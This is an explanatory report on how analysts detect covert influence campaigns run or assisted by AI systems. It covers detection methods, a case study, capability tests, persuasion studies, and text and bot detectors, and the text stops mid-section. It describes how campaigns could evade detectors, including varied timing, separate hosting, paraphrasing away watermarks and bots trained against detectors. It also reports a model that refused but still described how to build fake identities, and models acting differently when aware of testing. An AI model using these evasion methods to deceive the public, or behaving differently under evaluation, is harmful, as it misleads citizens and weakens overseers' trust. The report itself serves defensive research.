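# Detecting influence campaigns run by AI systems more capable than the analysts

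## How influence campaigns are found, and what "smarter than the analysts" means

An influence campaign is an organised effort to change what people think or do while hiding who runs it, or that anyone does. Governments aim these campaigns at rivals and at their own citizens, political operators use them at home, and private firms sell them to clients. Most rely on fake social media accounts, invented journalists and websites that pose as local newspapers. The analysts who look for them work at platforms, AI companies, governments, newsrooms and research groups. For most of the field's history, people designed the campaigns. AI systems now do part of the design, which raises the question of which detection methods would still work against a system that plans, writes and anticipates better than the analysts do.

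Definitions of an influence campaign, also commonly called an "influence operation", differ mainly over concealment. A joint report from a NATO-accredited centre and its Ukrainian counterpart, *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), defines an influence operation as coordinated activity to sway an audience for the influencer's benefit. That definition would include ordinary advertising campaigns. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds an intent to deceive or to influence covertly. Concealment is what matters for detection, because a campaign that openly identifies its source does not need to be detected.

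Detection means establishing that a campaign exists and which accounts or outlets belong to it. Attribution means establishing who is behind it, with a stated level of confidence. Analysts can complete detection and make almost no progress on attribution. Smith and colleagues describe several degrees of precision in attribution. It may identify only the country where the operators are based, or it may identify an organisation whose orders remain unclear, an organisation acting for a government, or the individuals who did the work and the authority they worked under.

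### Why analysts look at behaviour

Checking whether posts are true fails to identify influence campaigns because most of what they post is opinion, selective emphasis or real news. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, noted that most campaign content isn't provably false and would be acceptable political speech if real supporters posted it. The company therefore acts on deceptive behaviour: hiding the organisation behind a campaign, making it look more popular or trustworthy than it is, or evading enforcement. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) adds a political reason to judge provenance and coordination instead of truth, which is that nobody then has to act as central arbiter of truth.

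Facebook prohibits what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing. An older version of the rule, in the change log of parent company Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, covers multiple accounts or pages working in concert with fake accounts at the centre. The current version requires "particularly sophisticated" deception, in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or appear authentic. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, object that a definition built around adversarial actors appears to let other coordination thrive. Some organised activity therefore falls outside the rule even when analysts can see it.

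Behaviour is also ambiguous, because real people who believe a campaign's message repeat it, organise around it and post in bursts. Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019) say in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* that distinguishing orchestrated operations from the organic behaviour of an online crowd is a persistent challenge. According to Schroeder and colleagues, methods for detecting coordination generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. A campaign designer who can remove that similarity takes away much of the advantage that analysts gained by judging how accounts behave instead of whether their posts are true.

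### The working doctrine

*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) sets out the simplest of the few frameworks that analysts share. Its "ABC" separates manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content, which can come to light years apart. In one of the paper's examples, seemingly unconnected Twitter accounts spread news of a toxic chemical incident in Louisiana on 11 September 2014. Officials soon recognised the content as a hoax. It emerged later that the accounts had coordinated to simulate a local panic. Platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm the actor, the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg.

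The order reflects who has access to the evidence. Every user can read a post, but platforms hold most of the data on behaviour and actors, and François calls the gap in access between platforms and everyone else immense. Later writers have extended the framework. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposes a D for distribution, and some groups use ABCDE, where D stands for degree of spread and E for effect.

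DISARM is a catalogue of the behaviour seen in influence campaigns. Volunteers began it in 2017 and launched it in 2019 under another name, according to the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework*. It is modelled on a catalogue of hacking methods that cybersecurity teams use. Version 1.6.1, as Debunk.org describes it in *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*, divides a campaign into four phases (plan, prepare, execute, assess), which contain 16 tactics and 391 techniques. Each technique has a code that means the same thing in any language, such as T0085.001 for "Develop AI-Generated Text", so analysts can count how often a technique recurs across cases. Analysts can't tell from the codes alone who ran a campaign, because unrelated campaigns can use the same techniques. Two analysts can also file the same act under different codes. The catalogue is public, so someone designing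 a campaign can read it too.

For reach, analysts use the six categories that Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), set out:

1. The campaign stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
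6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The scale's main attraction is that it relies on evidence outsiders can check at the time. It suits campaigns designed to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) highlights campaigns that do not need wide exposure, such as those that build relationships or settle into a community. A campaign in a low category may therefore have failed, may have been caught early by analysts, or may be working slowly, exactly as its designer intended.

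### One discovery from start to finish

GTG-54002, a case Anthropic published in September 2026, is an example of ordinary detection work. The network consisted of about 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms, an X account for each, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the articles and spread them. Anthropic attributed the network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France.

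The operators registered the sites' domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July of that year, and many had AI-generated profile photos. Claude wrote the articles to a rigid template, with exact character limits and three or four internal links per article, which helped the sites climb in search rankings. Some articles were wholly original, while others slanted real reporting. The network would slant the same source story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The articles carried the bylines of invented journalists. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

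Anthropic found the account through its existing investigations of influence operations. The clearest sign of coordination dates from 11 September 2025, when the network's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operators had adjusted the tone for each regional audience, and numerous X accounts posted the links at the same time. This is suspicious, though newspapers that run the same agency story can also publish nearly identical text within minutes. The hosting was much stronger evidence, because all the sites ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment, and its identifier led to one operator account.

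Anthropic banned the account and the organisation, and published identifiers so that other companies could act. It put the campaign in Category Two, with little visible engagement from real readers, and says that it disrupted the operation early. The report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so at least eleven weeks passed between the three-minute burst and the ban. "Early" must therefore mean before the campaign had gained much of an audience.

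Anthropic saw signs that one or more customers with a stake in the Congo-Rwanda conflict were paying for the network, but it could not confirm any and found no evidence that a government directed the work. The 318 articles about the DRC typically took its government's side, but they make up less than 4% of the output. A better clue to who paid is probably that the vast majority of the fake personas that followed the network's accounts in its first weeks had ties to the DRC.

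Anthropic does not sort its clues by how avoidable they were, but the sorting matters a good deal for a more capable designer.

| Clue | Mistake or hard to avoid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical articles within three minutes | Mistake | Nothing in the campaign's purpose required it |
| One deployment behind about 70 sites | Mistake, but a thrifty one | Separate arrangements cost money and labour |
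| Domains and accounts that all began in the same weeks | Partly avoidable | Start dates can vary, but a new account has no past |
| Artificial faces and non-existent reporters | Partly avoidable | A better picture is easy to get; a reporter whom others have met is not |
| Hundreds of accounts spreading the same links | Hard to avoid | The client pays for apparent breadth, and someone has to distribute the articles |
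| Repeated support for one side of a conflict | Hard to avoid | The message is what the client is buying |

A campaign can hardly avoid leaving the clues in the lower rows, but these clues prove the least, because sincere activists also take one side and share each other's links. In the LKM case, the proof came from the campaign's mistakes.

This kind of timing error recurs. A French government agency identified 13 fake news sites that it said the state-run China Global Television Network managed. According to Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media*, Graphika had earlier found 11 sites whose posting schedule matched the broadcaster's to the minute. Smith and colleagues list reused infrastructure and closely spaced registration dates among the standard signs of central control. Human operators keep leaving these signs because uniformity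 takes little effort and usually nobody looks for them.

### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a platform hosts 1,000,000 online communities and 100 of them are influence campaigns, a base rate of one in 10,000. A detector that catches 90% of the campaigns and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 genuine communities will flag 90 campaigns and produce 9,999 false positives. An analyst who picks a flagged community at random has less than a 1% chance of finding a campaign.

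A flag from the detector is useful evidence because it is 90 times as probable for a campaign as for a genuine community (90% against 1%), a figure called the likelihood ratio. But the odds that a community is a campaign start at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 111. For half of the flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine community in 11,000.

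Analysts get round this by combining clues. If a second test is just as good and its errors are independent of the first test's, the two tests together flag 81 campaigns and about 100 genuine communities. Adding a third such test leaves 73 campaigns and about one false positive, but misses 27 campaigns. It is also doubtful that the errors would be independent in practice. For example, a legitimate newspaper chain might run 70 local sites from one server and send the same agency story to all of them. The timing and hosting tests would both flag it for the same innocent reason. The LKM network differs from such a chain in having invented reporters and a hidden common owner, which take an investigator some time to establish.

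Leads help even more, because they raise the base rate. Suppose a tip or an existing investigation narrows the search to 1,000 communities, of which 10 are campaigns. The same detector now gives 9 true alarms and about 10 false ones, which an analyst could check in a morning. This is why so many discoveries begin with someone already looking in the right area.

A more capable designer makes flags less reliable by hiding campaigns better. If this cuts the catch rate from 90% to 9%, analysts get 9 real campaigns alongside the same 9,999 false alarms. They can loosen the detector to catch more, but they will also flag more genuine people, who may belong to a protest movement in the middle of an election. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train groups of AI agents to copy the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. If the copy were perfect on everything a detector measures,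 the likelihood ratio would fall to 1 and a flag would carry no information.

### Three senses of "smarter"

People who worry about a designer smarter than the analysts can mean at least three separate abilities, and each bears on different clues.

An AI system could be more capable than the analysts at writing and persuading. Language models have already shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings, as Schroeder and colleagues note, and their fluent, varied text removes the copied phrases that once exposed crude campaigns. But better writing helps less with secrecy than one might expect. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic told Claude to remove the habits of machine-written text, and most of the output read like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic still found the operation, after a tip from researchers who follow the Wagner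 Group, the Russian mercenary organisation. Persuasiveness can even make a campaign harder to hide, since a campaign that reaches Category Four has journalists reading it.

Planning and secrecy are a different skill. The operator has to keep dozens of outlets and hundreds of personas consistent for months without letting them share anything that links them. The LKM network's prose was good enough to fill 70 sites, but the network failed at secrecy because the sites shared hosting, which better prose would not have fixed.

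Another relevant ability is predicting what analysts will look for. Any large operation has regularities that its designer never thought about, and the designer can't remove them all. A designer who can predict which ones analysts will check can remove those and leave the rest. Public catalogues, case reports and feedback all help with this. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until none did. This worked because the group could monitor what the products detected. The designer of an influence campaign knows less about a platform's internal detectors and must learn mostly from which accounts disappear. François argues for more openness about enforcement, but says the readers of enforcement notices would include bad-faith actors who want to know the telltale signs.

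The relevant capability gap is how much better the system designing the campaign is than the analysts and their tools at the tasks that determine whether the campaign is found. A system could write better than every analyst and still have no such advantage if detection depends on a hosting record.

Being smarter also does not by itself give the designer data, accounts, money or time. Platforms keep their records private, which puts outside researchers at a disadvantage, and Smith and colleagues report that access restrictions in 2024 and 2025 made this worse. But the designer is an outsider too, so to imitate ordinary users it has to guess what ordinary use looks like in records it has never seen. Accounts need upkeep. In a Malaysian case, Anthropic found about a thousand fake accounts, each with a warm-up period to make it look real before use. Money limits how much of a network can be built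 from separate resources, and Schroeder and colleagues accordingly say defenders should aim to make attacks more expensive and riskier, since they think foolproof prevention is out of reach.

A more capable AI system can supply some of these things. It can replace staff and run a thousand personas around the clock, so the campaign depends little on human patience. But it can't make a new account older. Several of the campaigns in Anthropic's report were timed to national elections, and operators who need an account with a two-year history by polling day must either open it two years earlier or buy an old one. Buying one takes money and leaves a seller who knows about the sale.

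## How well AI systems can run a campaign on their own

In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a new test in which a language model has to run a whole influence campaign by itself. The best model met about half of the success criteria. By September a newer model scored close to full marks on a harder version. But the people it tried to influence were simulated, and most real campaigns that analysts catch are crude and have few readers. Estimates of how close AI systems are to designing campaigns more skillfully than the analysts could depend on how much weight each of these facts is given.

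### What counts as a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues describe the designer's likely instrument as a "malicious AI swarm", a set of AI-controlled agents with five traits:

1. It keeps persistent identities and memory.
2. It coordinates towards shared goals while varying tone and content.
3. It adapts in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to human replies.
4. It needs very little human oversight.
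5. It can work across several platforms.

The LKM network of fake local newsrooms had some of these traits, but its templates and synchronised posting were close to an older style of campaign. Schroeder and colleagues contrast that style, which relies on repetition, manual scheduling and fixed scripts, with swarms.

Part of the paper documents what has already happened. Language models cheaply produce falsehoods that readers rate as more human-like than those written by people. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of rarely visited domains, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them as training data.

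The more alarming claims are projections. One operator could run thousands of personas that adapt locally and synchronise with a central node only occasionally. Swarms may test millions of small variations in wording and spread the most effective ones faster than people could. They could also stay in a community long enough to change its language and sense of identity. Schroeder and colleagues say the resulting harms to democracy depend on how platforms rank content and what they reward. None of the real cases in the paper is a swarm with all five traits.

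Minimal oversight matters most for detection because a campaign with few human staff has fewer people who can make careless mistakes, quarrel over pay or talk to a journalist. Minimal oversight is also the trait that Anthropic's test comes closest to measuring.

### The test and its scores

The test puts a model in a simulated social media environment, where it has tools for operating on the platforms and faces moderation and opposition. In one of the two scenarios, voter suppression, a user tells the model to fake a grassroots movement that lowers turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the other, domestic polarisation, the model has to find divisions between demographic groups and deepen them with emotional messages tailored to each culture. Anthropic uses a helpful-only model, a version with reduced safety training, so that refusals do not hide what the model could do.

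In April the strongest model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners for cyberdefence. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a web summary of the results, reports that it met an average of 59.5% of 70 success criteria for voter suppression and 42.1% of 70 for polarisation. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, scored 54.4% and 33.7%. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most operational steps, and outside evaluators agreed. The model was weak at managing personas and networks, coordinating content delivery and large-scale social engineering. These tasks mostly depend on planning and secrecy, which were also weaknesses of the LKM network.

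Anthropic then changed the test, so the April percentages are not comparable with later scores. In the version introduced with Claude Opus 5 in July, the model has to find phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts. It can read replies to its posts, and the operator may change the campaign's objective halfway through. Higher difficulty now means more personas, a different set of platforms and a longer campaign, rather than more friction from the platform. Anthropic also rewrote the scoring rubric and raised the number of runs at each difficulty level from three to eight. It reports the median score, out of 32, at the highest level.

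Anthropic kept this method for its September test of Claude Mythos 5.1, which makes the following scores comparable.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Domestic polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored at least five points higher than Mythos 5 in both scenarios. Each median comes from only eight runs, so a difference of a point or two between models could easily be noise, but a gain this large in both scenarios probably isn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, places that model above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1, so Mythos 5.1's result was not an outlier.

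Opus 5 earned 73% of the rubric points in one scenario and 81% in the other, yet Anthropic judged that it would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign. The score therefore doesn't measure how well a model can run a campaign on its own. The last few points may matter much more than the first twenty, because a campaign that does most things well is still easy to detect if it links all its accounts together.

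### Why Anthropic called the result inconclusive

Anthropic has two thresholds for manipulation risk. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation from end to end, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

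Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appears saturated, meaning that the model is at or near the simulation's maximum score. Anthropic is building a harder test, which saturation justifies. However, a model far beyond Tier 2 would also score near the maximum, so saturation is no reason to think that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the threshold.

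Its other argument is stronger. Claude plays the people whom the campaign targets, and persuading a simulated user is weak evidence that a real person would be persuaded, or that the change would last. Tier 2 depends partly on these effects on real people, but they matter less for detection. Whether analysts find a campaign depends largely on how well its designer handles accounts, timing and setbacks, and Anthropic accepts that the helpful-only model has "operational capability in running influence campaigns".

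For an analyst, the larger gap is that the score only measures how well the model executes the campaign. The simulated platforms ban accounts and limit how fast they can post, and the model has to keep going. A campaign could survive this and still be obvious to an investigator who compared hosting records or traced payments. The test also leaves out some of the hardest constraints, such as a client's budget and the wait for new accounts to age. Models may also behave differently in a test than they would elsewhere. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that a judge found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

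The ordinary versions of these models refuse when asked to run either scenario. This gives limited protection, because real operators rarely ask for the whole job in one request. The LKM operators got thousands of articles from Claude, and an article about a war looks like ordinary work. A refusal can also contain useful information. In a separate election test, a user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with fabricated identities. Anthropic reports that the model kept declining but described in prose how someone could construct such a list. A well-funded operator could avoid refusals altogether by removing the safety training from a model whose weights are public.

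Other developers have treated the risk differently. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities tracked by its Preparedness Framework, choosing to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. DeepMind's definition concerns large changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, which a model could cause through conversation even if it couldn't run a network of accounts.

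### Coordination without a commander

Anthropic's test gives one model control of the campaign. A swarm of agents could instead run a campaign by coordinating among themselves. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye et al., 2025) simulates this, with some language-model agents promoting a campaign and others acting as ordinary users.

One study compared three levels of organisation. At the lowest level, the campaign agents shared a goal but did not know who else was working towards it. At the middle level, they knew who their teammates were. At the highest, they also deliberated and voted on a common strategy. As organisation increased, the agents formed denser clusters, repeated more similar narratives and amplified each other's posts more closely in time. Telling agents who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as having them deliberate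 and vote.

A human client could therefore leave much of the day-to-day direction to the agents. An investigator looking for a chain of orders may find only a shared goal and a list of names. But the agents also grew similar in the ways that coordination detectors look for, even though nobody had told them to synchronise. The experiment suggests that a designer would have to work to get variety, but it can't show whether a designer could do that and keep the coordination, because these agents were not trying to hide.

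### Persuading real people

Researchers have tested how well AI systems persuade real people much more thoroughly than how well they manage campaigns. One of the largest studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than increasing the model's size or tailoring its messages to the person it was talking to.

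This suggests that less capable systems can be dangerous too. If persuasiveness depends mostly on training and instructions, a fairly small model can be a good persuader, and its operator does not need access to a leading company's best system. The models in the study persuaded largely by packing their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. Journalists and fact-checkers can catch false claims, but a false claim doesn't reveal which accounts belong to the same campaign.

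Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies, because most have already made up their minds. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one candidate before real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). In the United States in 2024, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. These are large effects for a single political conversation, though a shift on the scale doesn't necessarily mean a changed vote.

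Studies disagree about how much personal targeting adds to AI persuasion. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 was given basic personal details about its opponent, such as age, gender and political leaning, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Without those details, it had no clear advantage over people. Hackenburg and colleagues found only small gains from personalisation in a far bigger sample, and their result is probably the better guide. If so, a campaign's designer loses little persuasive power by not collecting data on its targets, and avoids the traces that collecting it would leave.

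The participants in all these experiments had agreed to a conversation, whereas an influence campaign has to get strangers to stop scrolling, reply and keep replying. The closest thing to a test of this is an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit without telling the people involved. Over the four months to March 2025, accounts run with language models posted more than 1,700 comments in a forum where users invite others to change their minds and award a mark to anyone who succeeds. Some accounts posed as people with relevant personal experience, including a trauma counsellor. The researchers' draft reported that the accounts' success rate was three to six times the human baseline, and that users never raised the concern that an AI had written the comments. The forum's members found out when the researchers told the moderators. After a public outcry, the team decided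 not to publish.

AI-run personas have already persuaded real people who did not know they were talking to AI. The setting was unusually favorable, because everyone in the forum had asked for counterarguments. The researchers also said they checked each comment before posting it, which is much more than 10% human oversight. No one was looking for a campaign, so the users' failure to notice is weak evidence of what a platform's investigators would have found in the account records.

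### What real campaigns have achieved

Actual campaigns have been much less impressive. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) distinguishes the three things in the title, which arguments about AI propaganda often confuse. A campaign can produce a lot of material without persuading anyone, or persuade some people without gaining power, in the sense of changing an election, a policy or who gets listened to. DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but says questions remain about whether they influence public opinion. The article opens with cases of production and planning: Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used it to produce articles.

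The best-studied older case is the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign around the 2016 US election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans more than once and combined their answers with data on the posts in their Twitter feeds. In this group, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures to the agency's posts. Strong Republicans received most of the exposure, and posts from domestic politicians and news media far outnumbered the Russian ones. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

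When exposure is this concentrated, the number of posts is a poor guide to influence. A campaign can report millions of views to its client when a small group of people, many of whom already agree, have seen the same material repeatedly. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency wanted to sow uncertainty and distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout might not detect. They attribute part of the agency's limited effect to the cost and slowness of human labour. That is plausible, but cheaper labour alone would not have put the posts in front of different people.

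AI has not obviously made influence campaigns more effective so far. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in May 2024, covered five campaigns that had used its models, and none scored above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. *Cheap Tricks*, by Graphika, a company that maps online networks, reviews well-documented AI-assisted campaigns, including the Russian operation Doppelgänger and the Chinese operation Spamouflage. Graphika found that these campaigns, like the LKM network, had become faster and larger while the quality of their content stayed low, although researchers had expected AI to make them more sophisticated.

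*Five Myths About Influence Operations* (2026) is more sceptical still. It uses 25 million tweets from seven state campaigns to dispute several standard beliefs, including that campaigns manufacture their own virality, learn from feedback and have become indistinguishable from ordinary users. This suggests that state operators are less skilled than many assume. But AI swarms are supposed to add the ability to learn from feedback and pass for ordinary users. If past campaigns did neither, their results are a poor guide to how well a swarm that did both would perform.

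The record also includes only campaigns that analysts caught, so any that were good enough to escape detection are missing. Most of the recorded campaigns ran on weaker models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers eight months of misuse, and all but one of its cases involved models below the company's strongest classes, Fable and Mythos. The evidence about what campaigns achieve therefore includes almost nothing on the models that scored highest on the campaign test.

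A campaign can also succeed with low engagement. The Pravda network appears to be aimed at software, so counting its human readers would not show whether it is working. A harassment campaign may need to reach only one journalist or official, who may leave public life before anyone establishes that the abuse was organised. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even welcome exposure, because news of a fake campaign makes people doubt real accounts too.

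Still, some causes of low reach don't depend on the designer's skill. Attention is scarce, most people ignore strangers, and a foreign campaign competes with politicians and media who can say similar things openly to much larger audiences. A better designer might give up on mass reach and use its personas for private conversation, where the experiments found the strongest effects. Suppose 1,000 personas each complete two conversations a day with people they have not approached before. In 90 days they would reach 180,000 people, perhaps without posting anything that outsiders would notice. But if only one in a thousand of those people reported the account, the platform would receive 180 complaints.

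## Telling machine-written text and fake accounts from real ones

A platform that receives 180 complaints about persuasive strangers has to work out whether a person is behind each account. It can examine the account's posts or its record, or demand proof that a person exists. The campaign's designer controls the posts and much of the record, so a more capable designer can make both more convincing. Proof of personhood depends on things that intelligence alone doesn't supply, such as a body or a passport.

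### How text detectors work

The oldest detectors score how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so an analyst can run a suspicious text through one and measure how probable its words are on average. In the simplest version, which *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses as a benchmark, a high average counts as a sign of machine writing. But people write predictable prose too, especially in a second language. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%.

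Trained classifiers are usually much better. A developer collects texts known to be written by humans or machines and trains a neural network to tell them apart. Pangram, a leading commercial detector, is trained on human texts alongside machine texts that closely match them, which should keep the network from relying on differences in topic.

Watermarking needs the AI company's help. In the best-known scheme, a secret rule sorts words into a "green" list and a "red" list based on the preceding word, and the model favours green words. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green words. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, cite a catch rate of 99.8% for this scheme on news articles, with 1% false positives. In their own tests, repeated rewriting by another model cut the catch rate from 99.3% to 9.7%. By querying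 the watermarked model a million times, they also inferred enough of the secret rule to help a person write text that the detector would flag. A watermark can therefore lead analysts to miss machine-written text or flag human writing, and a designer can avoid it by using an open-weight model without one.

### Accuracy in 2026

Detectors are now very good at recognising long, unaltered machine text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested general-purpose AI models and Pangram 4.1 on about 36,000 documents, including essays, news and fiction. Given only the text and a simple prompt, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents, the same share as Pangram. Of 9,687 human-written English texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One author works for Pangram, but the finding that general-purpose models match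 its product does not favour the company.

The documents averaged 751 words, though, and a reply on social media may have only twenty. *When Detection Fails* (2025) covers models fine-tuned to write like ordinary social media users, and reports that for two small Llama models, no statistical score caught more than about 22% of the posts at a 1% false positive rate. A trained classifier caught between 69% and 99%, but under idealised conditions. A classifier needs examples to learn from, and analysts are unlikely to have any from a designer's private model.

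New models can also make existing detectors fail. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts, then trained detectors on each vendor's past versions and tested them on the next one. For 18 of the 20 versions with predecessors, the detectors still caught more than 85% of the rewrites. But when Meta moved to its Muse-Glimmer model, the detection rate fell from above 99% to 3.8%. Running 23 specialised detectors together recovered most of that loss but wrongly flagged about one in eight human-written abstracts.

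Pangram 3.3.2, an older version, wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts in the same study. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. This is compatible with the 97% that Desai and colleagues found, because the abstracts were much shorter and the models were rewording human work instead of writing their own. Much campaign material is more like the abstracts; the LKM network, for example, slanted real news reports. Deliberate disguise makes detection even harder. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), high Pangram scores largely disappeared after software rewrote the text to seem more human.

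AI models can sometimes identify which company's model wrote a text, and so could tell analysts whose logs to ask about. According to Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but only about 20% of texts from eight other developers' models. It attributed nearly all texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude, so an analyst who trusted its answer would ask the wrong company.

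Most people can't tell machine text from human text unaided. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only 2 of 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above chance. In one of the studies, 565 people did no better than guessing when they judged whether social media accounts were bots. In another, which was very small, people identified an AI conversation partner 85% of the time when warned that it might be an AI and 52% of the time when not. The Zurich researchers' accounts argued with Reddit users who had no such warning.

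Experience of writing with AI makes people much better at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked five people who often write with AI to judge 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. People with little such experience flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and about the same share of the human ones. A platform could hire skilled readers for important cases, but the readers in this study were judging articles from known models, which detection software also identifies well.

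### Judging the account instead of the text

Botometer, a well-known bot detector for Twitter, used more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts and social connections to score how closely the account resembled known bots. Such a tool depends on new bots resembling old ones. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) recounts a 2017 finding that earlier classifiers became much less accurate on spam accounts engineered to look human. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) reports that Botometer, which was trained before ChatGPT existed, gave human-like scores to a network of bots that ran on a language model.

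Under controlled conditions, detectors trained on traditional datasets also lost accuracy on bots from BotSim, a simulated botnet driven by language models, according to the summary in *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026). Published accuracy figures may be too high to begin with, because test sets often compare bots with randomly chosen users, most of whom post little and are therefore easy to tell apart from bots. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends comparing bots with genuine users who post just as often, and testing detectors on later events than the ones they were trained on.

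One experiment trained bots against a detector before using them on real people. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed four campaigns of 20 bots each on a research platform with 225 recruited participants, 86 of whom took an active part. The software controlling the bots received rewards for influencing users and penalties when a bot detector suspended an account. It could adjust how often accounts posted, whom they followed and how strongly they expressed an opinion.

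Participants reported accounts they suspected were bots. The researchers scored these reports with F1, which combines the share of reports that were correct with the share of bots that were reported, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Native English speakers scored 0.516 and other participants 0.153. But human reports combined with AI predictions did better than either alone, so the 180 complaints would be useful even if most of the people who made them were poor judges.

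Automation is also an imperfect sign of an influence campaign. Some bots, such as those that post earthquake warnings, deceive nobody, and some campaigns employ people at troll farms.

### A limit on every text detector

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit that applies however clever the detector is. It uses two quantities.

**Total variation distance (TV)** measures how different two sources of text are. It is half the sum, over every possible post, of the absolute difference between the probability that a person would write it and the probability that the machine would. TV also equals the largest difference between the two sources' probabilities of producing a post in any one set. It ranges from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when no post could come from both.

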